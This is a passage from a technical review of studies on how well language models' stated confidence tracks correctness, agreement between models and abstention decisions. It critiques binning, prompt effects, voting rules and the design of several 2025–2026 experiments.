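The models varied widely. Claude Haiku 3 hardly changed its confidence as the questions became harder, so its overconfidence rose by almost one point for every point of difficulty. The overconfidence of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose by only 0.05 points. The correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Some of this difference may be due to memorization of the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues had another model read the answers, and it found strong signs of specific figures from the tables in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.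 The hard-easy effect remained among answers without such signs, but few of those came from the best reasoning models.

Michael and colleagues explain the effect by noting that confidence is a noisy signal that responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. Any such signal will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Confidence that followed agreement could produce the same pattern if models often made the same errors on hard questions, so the effect doesn't help decide between the two accounts.

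*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found extreme overconfidence in small models. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question, five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were right 16% to 29% of the time, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Verbalized ECE ranged from 0.61 to 0.78. Token-probability confidence was also too high, but its ECE was lower for every model, between 0.09 and 0.50. On four easier tests, neither measure was consistently better.

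### Bunched values and nearly empty bins

Models still state a few confidence values most of the time, as they did in 2023. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on questions about general knowledge, math and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, which it gave for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right.

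A diagram for such a model may have ten bins, but only two or three hold enough answers to estimate accuracy reliably. Calibration errors can also cancel out within a crowded bin. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 50 answers with confidence 0.91, all of them right, and 50 with confidence 0.99, of which 45 are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Yet confidence differs from accuracy by nine points in both groups, and the model was less confident in the group with no wrong answers.

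Training a model to be better calibrated doesn't necessarily remove the bunching. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models stated confidence below 0.5 in under 5% of their replies. They then trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that subtracted the squared difference between confidence and outcome. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise, because the model had only shifted its replies among the few values it already used. This kind of training reinforces the sampled replies that receive higher rewards, so it does little to reinforce a value that the model almost never states.

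The remedy was an extra stage of training beforehand, on a wide range of confidence values. The target for each answer was the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solved a question in 60% of attempts, its right answers got a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. With the success rate alone, both would have got 0.6, and training would not have taught the model to discriminate between right and wrong answers to the same question. The extra stage improved both calibration and discrimination.

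Small bins can make even perfectly calibrated confidence look miscalibrated. If the ten answers in the example's last bin each had exactly a 70% chance of being right, as the model stated, the observed accuracy would still differ from 70% by about 11 points on average, by chance alone. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, these differences add up instead of canceling out.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a study of forecasts about real events, a Claude model was right on 70% of the 20 forecasts it made with at least 90% confidence. This looks like marked overconfidence, but with so few forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 48% to 85%. The study also reports that GPT-5.2 was right on only 33.7% of 104 forecasts with an average confidence of 95.9%. That gap is too large to explain by chance, but it is hard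 to reconcile with the paper's statement that models were wrong on 15% to 32% of forecasts at that level of confidence.

Researchers often avoid small bins by giving every bin the same number of answers, as *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends. This works less well when many answers have the same confidence. If two thirds of the answers have a confidence of exactly 100, the researcher has to divide them among several bins at random, and chance differences in accuracy between those bins then count as calibration error.

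### Missing replies, prompt wording and marking

Some replies contain no usable confidence figure, and researchers handle them in different ways. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. But random answers at 25% confidence are perfectly calibrated on average, so this method can also lower a model's ECE. The method matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. Across the benchmark, most unusable replies were to questions about words in books, which models often declined to answer for copyright reasons.

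Michael and colleagues instead dropped unusable replies and kept only the questions that every model had answered properly, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with a phrase such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Leaving these out could make the models look more confident than they were.

A small change in the prompt can leave almost no confidence scores to plot. Karmakar and Chatterjee varied the wording of each question but kept the request for confidence the same. When asked whether film reviews were positive, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in at least 94% of replies with three of the wordings but in only 0.2% with a fourth, a failure that averaging over all the wordings would have hidden. When they asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, the rate for the fourth wording rose to 32%.

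The rating scale also affects a reliability diagram. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right from wrong answers somewhat better when models rated it from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100. When they allowed only values from 60 to 100, the models still gave figures near the top. To compare scales, they rescaled each figure so that the lowest allowed value became 0 and the highest became 1. A reply of 90 therefore counts as 0.90 on the 0 to 100 scale but 0.75 on the 60 to 100 scale, which moves it to a different bin.

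Errors in marking answers can distort a reliability diagram as much as errors in stated confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee's program normally took the first character of a reply as the answer. When they asked five models to reason step by step on a science test, the replies began with words like "Let" or "First", and average accuracy appeared to drop from 80% to 14%. They then had the models state a final letter after the same reasoning, and accuracy returned to 81%. A diagram based on the faulty marks would have shown severe overconfidence even if the models' stated confidence had been perfectly calibrated.

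## A direct comparison of confidence with correctness and agreement

A reliability diagram can show that a model's confidence is too high, but not whether that confidence predicts something other than correctness. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five language models the same yes-or-no questions and collected their answers, verbalized confidence and predicted vote shares, so they could compare confidence with both correctness and agreement. They conclude that a model's confidence reflects what other models will say and not whether those models are right. Their evidence for this is weak, but they have better evidence that models can predict votes and that polling the models rarely improved accuracy.

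The researchers released the work as a preprint in February 2026 and almost certainly published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. The Stanford AI Lab (2026) lists it among its ICML papers under the February title, with the same seven authors. One of them, Jessica Chudnovsky, used the new title for "our" conference paper in a July post that the lab shared. The conference version's summary for general readers repeats the conclusion about polling slightly more cautiously, saying that asking more models "usually" doesn't make answers more truthful. The summary doesn't mention confidence, and the detailed results here come from the preprint.

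### The questions and prompts

The five models were Gemma-3-4B from Google, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, and Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B from Alibaba. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. All five were released in 2025, and anyone can download them. Stronger models have appeared since and may behave differently.

Thirty-five of the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The other three sets had 100 questions each. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine, Com2Sense questions are about whether a short scenario makes sense, and Predict-the-Future questions are about events that took place after the models' training data ended. The preprint's abstract refers to five benchmarks, but its table lists only these four.

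Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used a separate prompt for each kind of information. In one, they asked only for a yes or no. In another, they asked for an answer and then a confidence rating from 0 to 100. For the predicted vote share, they asked "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?" and requested the percentage for no as well. They sampled 25 replies to each prompt for every question and model at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary.

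The confidence prompt doesn't define confidence, so a model might interpret the word differently than it would with a definition like the one Xiong and colleagues gave their models. The vote-share prompt doesn't ask for the model's own answer, so the researchers couldn't check whether the model predicted more yes votes when its own answer was yes. They counted replies with no readable figure as 50%. Many such replies would make any real link between the figures and correctness or agreement look weaker than it is.

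### Is confidence closer to accuracy or to agreement?

Confidence rises faster than accuracy in the reliability diagrams for all four sets. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that confidence doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

Two of the sets are poor tests of this. On Predict-the-Future, the models' individual answers were right 49% to 53% of the time, which is about chance. The models seem to have had no useful information about these events, so their confidence could hardly predict which answers were right.

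On Humanity's Last Exam, only 10% to 28% of individual answers were correct. Its creators tried their questions on leading models and kept those the models got wrong, so a low score can't show how often models share a misconception on ordinary questions. This selection also favors questions with a mistake in the answer key, because a model that gives the true answer to such a question is marked wrong. The low scores do suggest that errors carry over between models, since the creators chose the questions using different models from these five.

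Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also describe their main finding inconsistently. They write that confidence "instead tracks expected agreement", but in their discussion they write that it tracks expected agreement "nearly as strongly as it tracks accuracy". Elsewhere they call the correlation between confidence and accuracy weak. If the last two statements are both true, confidence correlates weakly with accuracy and slightly more weakly with agreement. That would be a reason to distrust confidence, but not to think it measures agreement. They give no correlation coefficient for either relationship, so readers can't tell how large the difference is or whether it could be due to chance.

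Their plot of confidence against agreement doesn't support the claim. It shows the mean confidence in the most popular answer and the share of answers that matched it, and agreement stays high even when confidence is low. If a model stated 95% confidence on one question and 60% on another, but nine in ten answers agreed on each, its confidence would depend on something other than agreement. However, if agreement was close to 100% on most questions, it varied too little for any measure to correlate strongly with it.

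The plot also shows observed agreement rather than the agreement a model expects. To test for expected agreement, the researchers would have to compare a model's confidence in an answer with the vote share it predicted for that answer. They collected both figures but do not report the correlation between them.

A better test would take questions where the majority answer is wrong and check whether a model is more confident when it gives that answer than when it gives a minority answer, as Koriat did with people. Judging by the reported accuracies, the majority of a model's 25 answers was wrong for about 140 of 175 model-question pairs on Humanity's Last Exam and about 130 of 500 on BoolQ. The researchers could have run this test wherever a model gave both kinds of answer. Their plot shows only the most popular answer, so it leaves out the model's confidence in minority answers.

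### Predicted vote shares

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues make a stronger case that models can predict votes, reporting that predicted vote shares correlate strongly with actual ones across the benchmarks. Nothing else in the preprint contradicts this. But a predicted vote share is a different measure from verbalized confidence, so accurate vote predictions aren't evidence that the confidence figures are also predictions of the vote.

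The plot of these predictions is less convincing than the reported correlation because errors on individual questions can cancel out. Each point represents one model and compares the average share that model predicted for the correct option with the average observed agreement. A point near the diagonal shows only that these two averages are close. For example, if a model predicts 20% for one question and 80% for another, but the actual shares are 80% and 20%, both averages are 50%.

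On the forecasting questions, a point near the diagonal may not show that a model can predict votes. When the answers are no more accurate than a coin toss, the correct option gets about half the votes on average. The average prediction for the correct option will also be close to 50% if the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes and yes and no outcomes are about equally common. If observed agreement is also measured for the correct option, as a diagonal of perfect calibration implies, the point would fall near the diagonal even for a model that couldn't predict votes at all.

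The researchers also conclude that models are better at predicting what others will say than at identifying what is true. Their choice of questions partly guarantees this result. No model could look up the outcome of a future event, and Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models could answer when it was built. Both choices make the truth harder to identify without making votes harder to predict. The comparison is fairer on BoolQ, where individual answers were right 61% to 80% of the time. But even there, "better" is hard to define, because answering yes or no and predicting a percentage have no common scale of difficulty.

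### Could a model simply project its own answer?

A model can predict votes well without knowing anything about other models. Suppose five models answer ten questions, and one of them always predicts that 90% will give its answer. On eight questions all five agree, so its prediction is off by 10 percentage points. On the other two, no other model gives its answer, so that answer gets 20% of the vote and the prediction is off by 70 points. Its average error is 22 points, less than half the 46 points it would get by always predicting 50%.

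The false consensus effect is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B for this effect. They had each model play 40 different college students and read four stories from a 1977 experiment on people. In one story, a class votes on whether to write term papers individually or in groups of three. For each story, the model chose an option and estimated what percentage of the general public would agree with its choice.

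In the original experiment, people chose an option themselves. This didn't work with the models, because in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, the model made the same choice for all 40 students. Choi and colleagues therefore told the model which option it had chosen, and tested it with each option. Without a false consensus effect, the estimated support for each option should be the same whichever one the model was told it had chosen.

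These are the average estimates of how many people would prefer individual term papers:

| Model | Told it had chosen individual papers | Told it had chosen group papers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 60.3% | 49.0% | 11.3 |
| GPT-4 | 60.0% | 59.7% | 0.3 |

Claude 3 in effect expected 60% of people to agree with whichever option it had supposedly chosen. GPT-4 gave nearly the same estimate whichever it had supposedly chosen on this story, but each of the four models, including GPT-4, showed a statistically significant effect on three of the four stories. The effect was generally smaller than in people, although Choi and colleagues couldn't test that difference because they didn't have the individual human responses. They also found that having a model reason repeatedly can reduce the effect.

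So a model's forecast can depend on its own supposed choice, and projection could account for some of the accuracy that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found. But the two studies differ. The stories have no right answers, and the models predicted the opinions of people, not of other models. The story prompt also stated the model's choice, which may have pulled the estimate toward that choice. The vote-share prompt of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues contained no earlier answer, although a model might still base its forecast on the answer it would have given.

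Projection can also be reasonable. If models are trained on much the same text, one model's answer is good evidence of what the others will answer. To test whether a model has information about the others beyond its own answer, a researcher would need questions on which it disagrees with most of them, and would check whether it predicts that disagreement. An average over all questions can't show this, because most of the average may come from questions on which the models agree.

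Denisov-Blanch and colleagues propose using the forecasts to flag risky questions, so that a system looks up evidence or declines to answer when it expects models to agree strongly. But a forecast of strong agreement doesn't distinguish a shared error from shared knowledge. On a set like BoolQ, where majorities are usually right, such a system would often check correct answers.

### What happened when the models voted

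The detailed voting results come from polls of a single model, with its 25 replies to a question treated as votes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared the average accuracy of individual replies with five ways of combining them. The first is a plain majority vote, which counts every reply equally. The second takes the reply with the highest confidence, and the third weights each reply by its confidence. The fourth weights the answers by their predicted popularity, and the fifth, the surprisingly popular rule, picks the answer with more votes than predicted.

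Averaging their results over the models at the higher temperature gives these accuracies:

| Question set | Individual reply | Majority | Highest confidence | Confidence-weighted | Weighted by prediction | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| BoolQ | 72.0% | 73.6% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Predict-the-Future | 50.7% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 49.1% | 50.5% |
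| Com2Sense (four models) | 63.7% | 46.4% | 48.1% | 46.1% | 44.2% | 49.7% |

On three of the four sets, no rule beat an individual reply by more than about two points. On Com2Sense, every rule did far worse than an individual reply.

The results for each model come with 95% confidence intervals, shown here in parentheses and rounded to whole numbers. All figures are percentages.

| Question set and model | Individual reply | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
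|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | | |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 | 28.7 (14–43) | 28.6 (14–43) | 28.7 (14–46) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 | 11.7 (3–23) | 9.2 (0–21) | 11.2 (3–23) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 | 8.7 (0–17) | 8.4 (0–20) | 8.4 (0–20) |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 | 25.1 (11–40) | 17.3 (6–29) | 22.8 (9–37) |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 | 20.2 (9–34) | 14.6 (3–26) | 25.4 (11–40) |
| **BoolQ** | | | | |
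| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 | 61.0 (51–70) | 62.1 (52–72) | 60.1 (50–70) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0 | 79.9 (72–88) | 78.0 (70–86) | 80.0 (72–87) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 | 80.0 (72–87) | 84.0 (76–90) | 82.0 (75–89) |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 | 77.0 (68–85) | 73.8 (66–82) | 75.9 (67–84) |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 | 69.9 (61–78) | 71.2 (63–80) | 72.1 (62–81) |
| **Predict-the-Future** | | | | |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.6 | 53.8 (44–63) | 52.0 (43–62) | 52.1 (43–62) |
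| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.1 | 49.3 (39–59) | 51.8 (42–62) | 47.7 (37–58) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.3 | 45.4 (35–55) | 46.9 (37–56) | 50.4 (41–61) |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.8 | 50.0 (40–60) | 48.1 (38–58) | 50.1 (40–60) |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.8 | 52.1 (42–61) | 53.8 (44–63) | 52.0 (42–62) |
| **Com2Sense** | | | | |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.5 | 38.9 (29–49) | 36.9 (28–46) | 45.0 (35–55) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.0 | 41.2 (31–51) | 41.1 (31–51) | 45.8 (36–56) |
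| Qwen3-32B | 51.7 | 28.3 (20–37) | 34.0 (24–44) | 32.8 (23–42) |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.6 | 77.1 (69–85) | 72.2 (63–80) | 75.3 (67–84) |

Confidence weighting did better than a plain majority vote in seven of the 19 cases, worse in nine and about the same in three. The changes ranged from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 7.8 points, both for Qwen3-32B. The 7.8-point loss was on Humanity's Last Exam, where it amounts to about three questions.

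Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that confidence weighting gives no benefit, but their test is too small to rule out a modest one. With 100 questions, most intervals extend about nine points either way, and with 35 questions many extend 14 or more. Comparing two rules question by question would be more precise, but they don't report this. Even with that comparison, if the rules disagreed on 10% of questions and one was truly three points more accurate, a researcher would need nearly 900 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

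The intervals for individual replies, not shown in the table, extend only one or two points either way. They appear to treat every reply as independent, even though many replies answer the same question, so they don't reflect how much accuracy would change with a different set of questions.

### Did weighting amplify misconceptions?

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues write that weighting by confidence amplifies the dominant misconception instead of correcting it. Accuracy figures can't show this, because if most of a model's replies to a question are wrong, the plain vote already gives the wrong answer, and giving those replies more weight increases their share without changing the result. For a given set of replies, weighting can lower accuracy only if the right answer wins the plain vote and a minority of more confident replies overturns it.

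On Humanity's Last Exam, the confidence-weighted vote gave about six more wrong results than the majority vote, out of 175 across the five models. Amplification of a popular error can't be the cause, and confidence may not be either. The majority vote used replies to the yes-or-no prompt, while the weighted vote apparently used replies to the confidence prompt, and the two prompts may have produced different answers.

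Looking for amplification would require comparing vote shares before and after weighting, but the preprint's tables give only the accuracy of the winning answers.

### The surprisingly popular rule

An appendix to the preprint contradicts the main text on the surprisingly popular rule. In the appendix, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues write that the rule gives large gains on Humanity's Last Exam and lowers accuracy on BoolQ, but their results show neither effect. The rule's average accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was 19.3%, compared with 18.9% for a majority vote. On BoolQ it was 74.0%, compared with 73.6%. These results better fit their explanation in the main text, that the informed minority the rule depends on isn't reliably present among language models.

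The rule is also unlikely to work well in a poll of one model, because all 25 replies draw on the same knowledge and none can come from an informed minority. A reply that differs from the majority may only reflect random sampling. The prompt also has the model predict how language models in general will vote, but all the votes come from that one model. If the model consistently gives an unusual answer and correctly predicts that other models won't, the rule will pick that answer whether or not it is right.

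The rule also relies on errors in the predictions. If a model predicted its own vote shares perfectly, no answer would get more votes than expected, and the rule would give no basis for choosing one. The better models predict the vote, the smaller the gaps between predicted and actual shares, and the more easily chance can determine which answer the rule selects.

### An unexplained gap on Com2Sense

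Three of the four models tested on Com2Sense scored more than 23 points lower by majority vote than their individual replies did on average. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 62.5% to 38.9%, GPT-OSS-120B from 65.0% to 41.2%, and Qwen3-32B from 51.7% to 28.3%. Qwen3-235B rose from 75.6% to 77.1%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues don't explain the difference.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the average reply if a wrong answer gets slightly more votes than the right one on many questions. For GPT-OSS-20B, the majority was right on about 39 of 100 questions. Even if every reply to those questions was right, about 39% of the replies to the other 61 would have to be right for the average accuracy of all replies to reach 62.5%.

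With votes that close, a new set of 25 replies would often produce a different majority, so this model alone should show roughly a dozen changes. But between the two temperatures, the majority answer changed in only six of the 400 Com2Sense cases (1.5%) across all four models. The two accuracy figures may come from different sets of replies, or the scoring may contain an error.

The majority scores on Com2Sense are also suspiciously low. Its common-sense questions have two possible answers, so random guessing would get about 50%, but Qwen3-32B got only 28.3%. Either this model has a strong tendency to answer such questions incorrectly, or the figures are wrong and one of the study's clearest apparent cases of a shared misconception disappears. Until someone explains the gap, the Com2Sense results can't support a claim about voting or confidence.

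### Agreement on random strings

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models agree when no answer is correct. They showed each model a random string of characters and told it to choose A, B, C or D. Several pairs of models still gave positively correlated answers. The pattern was similar at temperature 0, where a model's replies vary very little, and at temperature 1.

They conclude that the correlation comes from biases the models share, not from shared knowledge. This is reasonable for the random strings, where knowledge can't help, but models may agree on factual questions for other reasons. Two models may both say that Paris is the capital of France because they learned it from similar text, even if they also share a tendency to choose certain letters. The experiment shows that agreement can arise without knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much of the agreement on BoolQ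 or Humanity's Last Exam arises that way.

The random-string prompt asks only for a letter, so the results also can't show whether confidence rises with this kind of agreement. A researcher could test this by also asking for a confidence rating. If models stated higher confidence in the letters that other models also chose, confidence would be related to agreement, and correctness couldn't explain the relationship.

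## Controlled experiments and measurements inside models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared a model's confidence with correctness and with other answers, but not with what the model did next. In June 2026, Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made that comparison to test whether verbalized confidence reflects how ready a model is to keep its answer.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

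The experiment uses three separate prompts. The model first answers a question. Kumaran then shows the model its answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct, using ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or, for some models, a number from 0 to 100. Finally, he shows the model its answer again and has it either commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which replaces the answer with "I don't know".

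The design comes from experiments on rodents. An animal smells a mixture of odors, goes left or right depending on which odor is stronger, and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. Those studies use waiting as the measure of confidence. A language model can state its confidence separately, so a researcher can check what the stated confidence predicts.

Kumaran calculated two AUROCs from the same answers. The AUROC for correctness is the usual one. The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a random answer the model keeps has higher confidence than a random answer it withdraws. He then defined

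decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

If confidence has an AUROC of 0.75 for abstention and 0.60 for correctness, the gap is +0.15.

He tested four models that answered without reasoning first (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. He also tested four that reasoned before answering (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode) on four sets, including Humanity's Last Exam. These are the median gaps, with the number of model and question-set combinations in parentheses:

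| Measure | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, labels | +0.13 (8) | +0.16 (16) |
| Verbalized confidence, numbers | +0.20 (7) | not tested |
| Token-probability confidence | +0.02 (8) | −0.03 (7) |

In the non-reasoning models, verbalized confidence also predicted correctness poorly. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token-probability confidence.

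Verbalized confidence still predicted abstention better than correctness in nearly every combination when the prompt didn't encourage caution. The standard prompt for the final decision warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Removing this warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on one question set from 72% to 35%.

### Would an honest estimate show the same gap?

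The gap can be positive even when confidence follows only correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states each of four confidence levels for 100 answers and keeps every answer with confidence above 60%.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | Keep |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | Keep |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | Withdraw |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | Withdraw |

The model keeps only the answers above a confidence cutoff, so confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.76, because some answers with 90% confidence are wrong and some with 30% are right. The gap of +0.24 is larger than the medians in the experiment, even though the confidence figures are genuine estimates of correctness. Any graded signal will predict a choice made by applying a cutoff to that signal better than it predicts the truth.

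Kumaran raises this objection and answers it with a second analysis, which treats token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence that its answer is right. For each non-reasoning model and question set, he fitted a straight line to predict verbalized confidence from token-probability confidence, then kept only the differences between the actual and predicted values. These residuals still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64 (0.67 in the paper's supplement), but their median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. When he instead predicted token-probability confidence from verbalized confidence, the residuals predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

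He concludes that part of verbalized confidence is related to the later decision and not to the truth. He argues that if confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome.

That last step holds only if the noise affects the stated figure but not the decision. Suppose a model gives two answers with the same token-probability confidence, and both are equally likely to be right. It misjudges one as 90% likely to be right and the other as 50%, states those figures, then keeps the first answer and withdraws the second. The remainder predicts the decision perfectly but doesn't predict correctness at all, even though the model was trying to estimate correctness and based both the figures and the decisions on those mistaken estimates.

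The second analysis shows that the part of verbalized confidence that token probabilities don't explain isn't extra evidence about the truth. In several combinations, it was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But the analysis can't tell us whether this part reflects a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief that the answer is right. The two are equally unhelpful for deciding whether to trust an answer, though they are different processes in the model, and Kumaran grants that a badly calibrated estimate of correctness can still count as confidence.

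The model gives both its confidence and its decision after seeing its own answer in a prompt, while the non-reasoning models' token probabilities come from the moment of answering. Some of the overlap between confidence and the decision may come from this similarity rather than from a shared inner state.

The evidence for reasoning models is weaker. Their token probabilities are poor predictors of correctness because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it. Kumaran therefore measured the probabilities near the end of the reasoning or just after it, but in four of seven combinations they still predicted correctness less well than verbalized confidence did. Subtracting such a weak measure leaves verbalized confidence nearly unchanged, so the remainder unsurprisingly kept most of its power to predict abstention (a median of 87%).

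### Where agreement fits in

Kumaran did not measure agreement with other models. A model might state high confidence in popular answers and also be more willing to commit to them, and agreement would then explain both. His closest control was for question difficulty, which he measured in one question set as the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got each question right. This changed the results very little. But difficulty is the same for every answer to a question, while other models can agree with one wrong answer much more often than with another.

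The answers needed for a better test probably already exist. Four non-reasoning models answered the same questions, so a researcher could count how many of the other models gave the same answer as a given model, and test whether that count predicts the model's confidence after controlling for the commit decision.

The experiment provides more evidence about agreement between a model's own answers. The non-reasoning models replied with a single option number, so the probability of an option is, apart from the rescaling, the share of repeated samples in which the model would choose it. Token-probability confidence is therefore close to self-consistency here. Subtracting it removes most of the agreement a model would have with itself, so self-consistency is a poor explanation for what remains.

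### Rating answers that the researchers supply

In an ordinary test, a model rates only the answer it gave, so different answers to the same question come from different models or samples, which may also differ in other ways. To avoid this problem, Kim and Kang used a prompt that asks for a guess and the probability that it is correct, and filled in the guess themselves. The model wrote only the probability, and they did not tell it where the guess came from.

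The experiment used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. For each question, the models were given the reference answer and, where possible, a wrong answer from another model. On average, they gave the right answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than the wrong one. The right answer received more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting each tie as half a win, the right answer won 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This rate directly measures how well the models' confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question.

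These models had a mean AUROC of 0.70 when they rated their own answers to different questions. The contrast suggests that much of the 0.70 comes from differences between questions rather than from telling right answers from wrong ones. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the pairs came only from questions that at least one other model had got wrong, which are harder than average.

When Kim and Kang supplied the answer to an unrelated question, the models' average confidence fell to 18%. Confidence was lower for absurd answers than for plausible ones, but it barely differed between plausible answers that were true and those that were false.

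Wording affected the models' confidence more than correctness did. Some trivia questions have several accepted forms of the same answer, and models gave the reference form 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative listed. That is twice the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The reference form also matched the models' correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative.

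On questions a model had answered incorrectly, it gave its own answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. Kim and Kang point out that the model wasn't told which answer was its own, so the extra confidence may reflect agreement with its existing beliefs rather than a preference for its own answers.

The results are evidence against the view that confidence mainly follows correctness, at least in small models. They fit self-consistency and the commitment account about equally well, since a model would probably keep an answer that it would produce itself. They don't test agreement with other models. Each supplied wrong answer came from another model, but Kim and Kang didn't sort the answers by how many models had given them.

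### Asking for confidence before the answer

If producing an answer makes a model more confident, asking for its confidence first should limit this effect. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* using Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. They show a model ten questions and ask how many it could answer correctly, from 0 to 10, and have it answer the same questions in a separate prompt.

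They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level, which makes nine tests per model. One of their comparison prompts also uses sets of ten questions but has the model answer them before it estimates how many it got right. That is the fairest comparison, because the estimates differ only in whether the model has answered. These are the average calibration errors over the nine tests:

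| Model | Confidence stated with each answer | Estimate for ten, after answering | Estimate for ten, without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

The averages in this table are recalculated from the nine individual results. The paper's column of averages swaps the figures for Claude and GPT-4o, so the 58% reduction that Xu and colleagues report for GPT-4o is Claude's, and GPT-4o's was 43%.

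The improvement was largest on expert questions, such as expert chemistry, where GPT-4o's error fell from 0.485 with the usual prompt to 0.161. On easy questions, the method often increased error. Llama's error on college biology, where it answered 90% of the questions correctly, rose from 0.014 to 0.171. A method that lowers every confidence estimate would produce this pattern, because it would help where a model is overconfident and hurt where it isn't. That doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's results, because its estimates also followed the difficulty of the tests more closely.

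An estimate that a model gives without answering can't depend on which answer it has written down, so it mostly reflects how hard the questions look. The lower error is therefore consistent with the idea that producing an answer adds unwarranted confidence, but it doesn't show whether that added confidence is a readiness to commit or something else. Because the method gives one number for ten questions, it can't identify which answers are right or distinguish between two answers to the same question, so it can't test whether confidence follows agreement.

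In another experiment, Xu and colleagues assigned the models roles. The models expressed more confidence as an expert and less as a layman or a randomly chosen person, but their accuracy was about the same in each role. Correctness therefore doesn't seem to explain the change in confidence. Agreement probably doesn't either, unless the roles changed which answers the models gave without changing how many were right.

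### Training a model to state its own consistency

Another approach is to train a model to state a chosen quantity and test whether it can. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its replies to trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554.

He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, counted the correct ones and converted the count to a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model on its own most common answer to each question, paired with that target. His preregistered plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't train on wrong answers.

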